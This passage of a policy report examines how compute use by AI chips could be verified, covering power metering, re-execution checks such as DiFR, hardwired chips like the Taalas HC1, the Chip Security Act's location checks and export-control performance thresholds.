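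The worst case assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, which may not be possible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues designed a schedule to draw the expected amount of energy, and it still hid at least 41%. When they let the inspector rerun the declared work under known conditions and added further restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. Power metering is therefore useful mainly as a supplement to re-execution.

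### Why two honest runs differ

Re-execution is complicated on GPUs because the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Computers round most results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With four significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding when it is added separately, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. A GPU may change the order depending on how many users it is serving, and a tiny difference can change which token the model chooses and all the text that follows. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt through a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to pick the most likely token every time.

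*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which reports that test, also presents a check that tolerates this noise. A language model normally gives each possible token a score, adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers, so nearly all their choices should agree.

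| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Here the verifier would pick B. If the provider picked A, the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3.0 for C would be suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

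Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,000 prompts. They varied the GPUs and software to reproduce the normal variation between honest runs, then introduced deliberate faults. Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. They measured detection by AUC, a score on which 1 means perfect separation of honest and faulty runs, and considered only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. When a provider secretly rounded the weights to 4 bits, the check achieved an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Comparing compressed activations instead of tokens revealed the 4-bit weights after just two tokens, but this method requires the provider to record the activations.

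The verifier also needs less computing time than the provider, because it can process a finished answer in parallel, often three to five times faster than the provider can generate it.

When the provider and verifier ran a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs, the check could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers or a rare sampling bug. Matching the hardware solved the problem. The experiment tested faults that resemble cost-cutting and programming errors, so it provides only limited evidence of how the check would perform against a government determined to deceive inspectors.

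### What hardwiring makes easier

None of these proposals was written for hardwired chips, so any claim about how well they would work on one is an inference. Several of the difficulties would be smaller.

Declaring the work would be simpler, for example. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner can declare a fixed number of inference steps in advance if the network is dense, and the HC1's Llama 3.1 8B is dense. The work of a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek R1 is harder to declare because the input determines which experts it uses.

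Compute accounting on an HC1 would amount to counting tokens. If a card's operator declares 1.3 billion tokens a day, out of the 1.47 billion possible at Taalas's reported speed, at most about 12% of the card's capacity remains for undeclared work, which can only be more output from the same model. Because the chip's precision is fixed, the operator also can't hide work by using a faster number format. Power readings would still vary with the voltage and the input.

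Runs should also be easier to match. Baker and colleagues recommend integer arithmetic for re-execution because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. In the hardwired gpt-oss design, the circuits count binary digits and combine the counts in a way fixed by the wiring. Taalas calls the HC1 fully digital, so two cards with the same prompt, adapter and random seed should give the same answer. If they consistently do, a single mismatched token is enough to justify investigating. One spare card could recheck 1% of the output of a hundred others.

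However, the verifier would need the exact rounded model. The HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, and the check by Karvonen and colleagues detects 4-bit rounding within 300 tokens. So an inspector who compared an HC1 with Meta's original weights would probably conclude that every card was running the wrong model.

With the right reference, inspectors could test every card in a data centre, because 300 tokens would take an HC1 about 0.02 seconds. They could also link the model to the factory's records. The manufacturer would register a hash of the two custom mask layers, and inspectors would take apart a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that the metal matched. The hash would not cover adapters, so the operator would have to declare each one separately.

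### Chips that outsiders cannot buy

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that any agreement tracking computing power has to specify which types of chip it covers. Each additional design lengthens that list and may need its own guarantee processor, power measurements and machine for re-execution.

Chips that companies design for their own use are the most awkward. Inspectors can buy an H100 and study it, but OpenAI built Jalapeño for its own data centres. OpenAI could lend inspectors some chips, but they would have to trust that the loaned chips had no backdoor and were the same as those in use. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to cross-check the results:

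- The operator converts its code to run on the inspectors' own hardware.
- Inspectors build a model of the chip's expected speed and power use, and compare it with measurements.
- Inspectors emulate the chip in software, which one of the experts they interviewed thought would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the real one.

Emulation could still work for very small samples. If inspectors checked one token in a million, the overhead would be about 1% of the original computation. The three models OpenAI has tested on Jalapeño already run on GPUs, so converting the code is more practical for them. But they are all mixture-of-experts models, and Karvonen and colleagues got their weakest results when they tested that type on mismatched hardware. Jalapeño probably differs from a GPU more than one NVIDIA GPU differs from another, so small deviations would be hard to detect.

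The number of different hardwired chips may be less of a problem for flexible guarantees than it seems. Taalas changes only two layers of the chip for each new model, so a guarantee processor in the shared base would carry over to every model built on it. Customers who replace their cards every year or two would also adopt a new mechanism faster than data centres that keep their GPUs for longer.

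### Adding a mechanism after manufacture

A manufacturer cannot add circuits to any finished chip, but a GPU offers more ways to add guarantees without new circuits than a hardwired chip does. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small programmable processors, and new firmware might let some of them serve as a guarantee processor. Outside devices can also read a GPU's high-bandwidth memory directly. The HC1 has no such memory, and Taalas has not described any programmable processors in it that could serve as a guarantee processor.

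An external interlock could fill much of the gap, because every prompt, adapter and answer has to pass through the card's connection to the server. At four bytes per token, an HC1 produces about 68 kilobytes of text per second, while the network cards Petrie and Aarne consider handle up to 100 gigabytes per second. A cheap device could therefore log everything the card produces. A card also draws only about 200 watts, so it would be much easier to enclose than a Blackwell GPU.

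An operator could get around the interlock by unplugging the card and using it in another machine, where a hardwired chip with no built-in lock would work just as well. To guard against this, inspectors would need seals, cameras or regular counts of the cards, as they would for any chip without a tamper-responsive enclosure.

### What the users asked

Even perfect proof of which model ran would not show what people used it for. An HC1 has the same weights whether it is answering customers' questions or writing propaganda. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an on-site language model could review a chip's instruction logs for signs of forbidden work. That might help with a GPU, because training and inference use different instructions. On a hardwired chip, the logs would look much the same whatever the user asked, so the reviewing model would have to read the prompts.

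Re-execution also requires the operator to keep prompts, but some customers pay for a service on condition that nobody keeps theirs. Baker and colleagues propose several compromises. Large customers could store their own records and produce them on request, small customers could be exempt, and operators could delete records after a few days if no discrepancy appeared. Inspectors could examine the remaining records on a sealed cluster that outputs little more than a pass or fail result.

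Storage itself is cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that it would add around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. The share would be higher for an HC1 because its tokens cost so little, but still only about 0.2% at The Kaitchup's figure of 0.75 cents per million tokens.

### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings are based on one researcher's review of published work and reflect the more cautious view where sources disagree. The last column of the table is an inference about hardwired chips.

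| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What a hardwired chip changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable | Little |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Can identify the model as well as the chip |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | Removes uncertainty about number formats |
| Attestation based on commercial security features | Near-term | A genuine chip identity also identifies the main weights |
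| Attestation that can resist a government | Requires research | The same, but physical attacks remain a problem |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research | A token counter may be enough |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Requires research | Unnecessary for the chip itself, which cannot train |
| FlexHEG certificates | Requires research | Simpler rules, but no way to add the circuits later |

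The mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature, though some already exist in a weaker form. NVIDIA's H100, for instance, has counters for its operations and memory use, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

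Rerunning inference does not have its own entry in the taxonomy. It is probably closer to practical use than proof of training is, because Karvonen and colleagues have released working code for vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. It still lacks a trusted cluster and an operator willing to take part.

### Shared components for many designs

Chipmakers could build the same open security component into different chips, so that inspectors would not have to examine each company's own circuits from scratch. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, is an open-source root of trust, a small block of circuits that protects a secret key, checks the chip's firmware at start-up and signs a report of the result. Ansari notes that flexHEG researchers recommend Caliptra or a similar project, OpenTitan, as a basis for the guarantee processor.

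A root of trust would be more informative in a hardwired chip than in a GPU, where a signed report of the chip's identity and firmware does not reveal which model the owner loads afterwards. The hardwired chip's identity would be enough to establish its main weights, provided the manufacturer had put the right key in the right chip. AMD now owns Taalas, so it could add Caliptra to future hardwired designs, but those designs would still need further circuits to count tokens or record adapters.

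A flaw in a shared component affects everyone who uses it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) worry that rival governments would suspect subtle backdoors even in an open design. One solution is for each of two blocs to make a guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could exploit a backdoor alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The enclosure would remain a problem, because experts can check a logical design much more rigorously than a physical barrier.

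Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's traffic instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps all traffic entering and leaving. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched those hashes. The same gateway could serve GPUs, Jalapeños and HC1s, although rerunning the work would still require suitable hardware for each. But an AI agent can generate millions of tokens inside a data centre and send out only a short result, so inspectors would also want a token count or power readings from the chips.

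## Location checks and export controls: the Chip Security Act and chips it may miss

Inspectors can check what a chip has run only if they know where it is, and the United States often loses track of AI chips once they leave the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

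The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to make such diversion easier to detect. It was written with GPUs in mind, and it is less clear how well it would work for specialised chips.

### What the act would require

Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, contains a detailed version of the bill, which a Michigan congressman filed in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The text Congress finally votes on may differ.

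The amendment covers chips and computers that US export rules already class as advanced, mainly under the codes 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It exempts chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, ordinary central processors, network switches, and any chip inside the United States.

The Commerce Department would have to make sure that every covered chip sent abroad has a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The amendment allows:

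- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic certification by an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips (an American company must also keep them under its continuous control)
- ping-based checks, in which a trusted server works out roughly how far away a chip is
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

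The amendment would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Commerce could waive the rules if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice first.

| Deadline after enactment | What Commerce does | Date if the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
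| 270 days | Publishes draft regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips | December 2027 |
| Two years | Completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Up to two years after that assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days, rather than a year, to require the basic mechanisms. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the comparison is easy to check, and the bill seems to have weakened further since the March 2026 version she examined. That version required the final rule to make companies report chips that failed a check, but under the June amendment the rule "may" do so. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be periodic. An owner who knows when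 inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at random.

### Where the bill stands

The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Chow (2026) reported that month in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Senate was set to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to its version. China's embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

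Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the bills' backers needed. The combined package was due within days, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, but had not as of 5 December.

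Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

### How a ping limits distance

A ping-based check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
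2. The chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves it, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, and the measured time covers a trip in both directions. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, then:

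maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

0.010 seconds × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server, and is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both computers need time to respond. If the server were in Singapore, this reply would rule out Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds by fibre.

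A smuggler can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would need a faster connection than the server assumes. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious regulator would take the same 10 milliseconds to mean that the chip could be up to 1,500 km away. A late reply is weaker evidence than a prompt one because the network may just have been busy.

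The method works less well near a border. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland, so a server there can rule out the mainland only if the chip replies in under 2 milliseconds. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At fibre speed, 32 km corresponds to a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds. This accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to detect a chip being moved to another company's building across the street.

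### Cost and feasibility

CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five types of location check: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and pings. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

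The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated, for each one, what both methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Feldgoise still considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious ping, and says pings have "serious limitations". Both methods are meant to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, and he does not expect either to stop it altogether.

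In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment.

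Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but NVIDIA's later actions support him. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). NVIDIA has not given a start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

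The association and Foster could both be right. NVIDIA can probably track its recent GPUs with software it already has, while a start-up selling its first chip may have nothing comparable.

### Whether custom chips can answer a ping

To answer a ping securely, a chip needs its own private key, protected storage for that key, and firmware that signs the server's number and that the owner cannot replace. If the key were unprotected, a smuggler could copy it to a cheap computer at the approved address, and that computer would answer every ping while the chip ran in another country.

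NVIDIA's H100 has much of this. It met Level 2 of the US government's FIPS 140-3 security standard, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a page by Corsec, the consultancy that helped with the process. Level 2 requires a device to show signs of tampering but not to erase its keys when someone breaks in, so a well-equipped smuggler might still be able to extract a key.

Much less information is public about custom chips. Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centres, so at least one company that designs custom AI chips has the expertise to do this. Taalas has not said whether the HC1 contains a protected key or the firmware to use one.

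The HC1's main memory could not provide a key unique to each chip, because the factory prints the weights with photomasks and every chip from the same masks holds identical data. Each chip would need a few fuses that the manufacturer sets individually after production, or a circuit that derives a key from tiny physical differences between chips. Both are standard and would take up very little area, but a designer has to include them before manufacture.

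Adding a protected key to a custom chip that lacks one would mean changing the hardware. The June amendment would neither require nor forbid Commerce to mandate such a change for location checks, and the stronger mechanisms that Commerce could require later may be built into hardware. The server might have a security chip that could answer pings, but this would locate the server rather than the card, which an owner could move to another machine. Unless Commerce required new hardware, it would probably have to rely on audits or certification. Pings did better than inspections in CSET's simulations, so custom chips could be among the more expensive to track.

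Certification suits chips like Jalapeño better. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for its own use, so if the company put some of these chips in a foreign data centre and kept control of them, it could certify that none had gone missing. Certification would be harder for Taalas's technology because AMD intends to sell it to customers.

### How the rules define an advanced chip

The act would apply only to chips that the export rules cover, and these rules depend mainly on arithmetic speed. They give each chip a score called total processing performance:

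score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations, so the score stays the same.

A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by selling several small, powerful chips instead of one large one. The H100's density is about 19.

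The Commerce Department set the following thresholds for data-centre chips in October 2023. It revises its rules often, so they may have changed since.

| Level of control | Score | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strictest | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second tier | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Second tier | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Commerce still uses the score in newer rules. In January 2026 it agreed to consider individual licences to sell chips to China if the chips score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB per second of external memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's H200 meets both conditions.

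Another rule took effect on 19 November. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), foreign data centres need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

### An estimate for the HC1

Taalas has not published a score for the HC1, but its reported speed allows a rough estimate. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token:

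17,000 tokens per second × 16 billion operations = 272 trillion operations per second

272 × 8 bits = 2,176

The chip measures 815 square millimetres, so its density would be about 2.7. With these numbers, the HC1 falls just outside every row of the 2023 thresholds. Its score is about 9% too low for the 2,400 limit, and its density is too low for the two rows that start at 1,600.

However, this estimate is based on the speed Taalas reports for one user, while the rules count a chip's theoretical peak, so the 8-bit figure of 2,176 is a lower bound. When the chip answers a single user, each token passes through the model's 32 layers in order, so the circuits for most layers are idle at any moment. If the chip can process other users' tokens in those layers at the same time, its peak could be up to 32 times as high.

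The rules also take into account the number of bits in the wider of the two numbers in each multiplication. The HC1's weights have 3 or 6 bits, but Taalas has not published the number of bits in the numbers these weights multiply.

| Assumption | Score | Density | Result under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit numbers, one layer at a time | 1,632 | 2.0 | Not controlled |
| 8-bit numbers, one layer at a time | 2,176 | 2.7 | Not controlled |
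| 16-bit numbers, one layer at a time | 4,352 | 5.3 | Second tier |
| 8-bit numbers, three layers at once | 6,528 | 8.0 | Strictest |
| 8-bit numbers, all 32 layers at once | 69,632 | 85 | Strictest |

The last row is probably unrealistic, because it would require the HC1 to do about 15 times as much arithmetic per watt as an H100. But an overlap of just three layers would put the chip in the strictest category, so the HC1 may well be controlled already. Only Taalas and AMD have the information to determine whether it is.

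It is also unclear what counts as a multiplication in a hardwired chip. A neuron in the gpt-oss design does only 16 multiplications for its 2,880 inputs. If a company counted only the multiplications the chip physically performs, it would report 1/180 as many as a GPU needs for the same result. Commerce could prevent this undercount by using the number of operations an ordinary chip would need for the same work.

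### Speed that the score leaves out

Even an accurate score would be a poor measure of how fast a hardwired chip answers one user. The H100 scores about seven times as high as the 8-bit estimate for the HC1, yet its memory limits it to about 420 tokens per second for a single user, a fortieth of the HC1's reported speed. The score counts all of the H100's arithmetic circuits, whether or not they are in use.

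The comparison is fairer when the chips serve many users. If memory didn't limit it, an H100 could process about 124,000 tokens per second at 8 bits, seven times as many as the HC1, in line with their scores. The rules are therefore a reasonable guide to a chip's total capacity, but a poor guide to its performance on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as a long chain of reasoning.

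A limit on memory bandwidth is even less informative. The HC1 has no external memory, so its bandwidth would count as zero under the January 2026 rule. A conventional chip would need about 51,000 GB per second to match the HC1's speed, nearly eight times the limit.

Hardwired versions of large models could score even lower. In Taalas's simulation, DeepSeek R1 runs on 30 chips at 12,000 tokens per second for each user. R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, so the system would perform about 890 trillion operations per second for one user, or 30 trillion per chip. At 8 bits, each chip would score only about 240. The theoretical peak would again be higher, perhaps by a large factor, but a regulator relying on published speeds would conclude that the chips were far too weak to need export controls.

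Under a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025, chip factories must presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip, whatever its speed. A factory can set this presumption aside if the designer has approval, or if a trusted company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The HC1 has 53 billion, so a Chinese company that ordered a similar chip from TSMC would probably run into this rule.

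### Specialised chips on older processes

A designer could avoid the transistor limit by using an older process and spreading the model over several chips. A 12- to 16-nanometre process fits a quarter to a third as many transistors into the same area as the HC1's 6-nanometre process, so the same model would need three or four chips of the HC1's size. With four, each chip would have about 13 billion transistors, and its share of the 8-bit score would be about 540. Ordinary links would be enough to connect the chips.

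Chips made on older processes use more energy for each operation and would probably be slower. Hardwiring the weights would offset part of this disadvantage, because the chip wouldn't have to fetch them from memory as a GPU would. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* proposes using processes as old as 28 nanometres. Chips that old mostly use flat transistors, and the rules leave out the area of flat transistors when calculating density, so only the limit of 4,800 on the total score would clearly apply.

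This weakens an assumption behind export controls, that a country without the newest factories cannot run AI efficiently. China can make chips on these older processes itself, and neither the Chip Security Act nor the limits on finished chips would affect those chips. The MATCH Act might, if it covered the machines needed for the older processes. But hardwiring would not help China train new models, and each new model would need new masks.

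### How much a missed chip would matter

The best defence of the current rules is that a chip like the HC1 poses little risk. Its model is small, and anyone can download it. A smuggled GPU can train models and switch to better ones, which the HC1 cannot do. It therefore makes sense for investigators to concentrate on GPUs, and a rule that leaves out the HC1 may be working as intended.

This defence depends on the model being small and public. If a company hardwired a leading model, the export rules would classify its chips by arithmetic speed, although most of the risk would come from the model. A buyer could use thousands of such chips to run cyberattacks or automate research without training anything. If the developer had kept the weights secret, a government able to read the metal in the chips might also recover them.

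Commerce could instead classify hardwired chips by the model they contain, which the manufacturer would know before it made the first mask. Chips containing an old open model might need no licence, while those containing a leading closed model would need one even if they scored below 1,600. The act's clause on "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" might let Commerce require location checks for such chips without new legislation. But the clause would not cover chips for phones and household devices, because the act exempts anything not designed or marketed for data centres.
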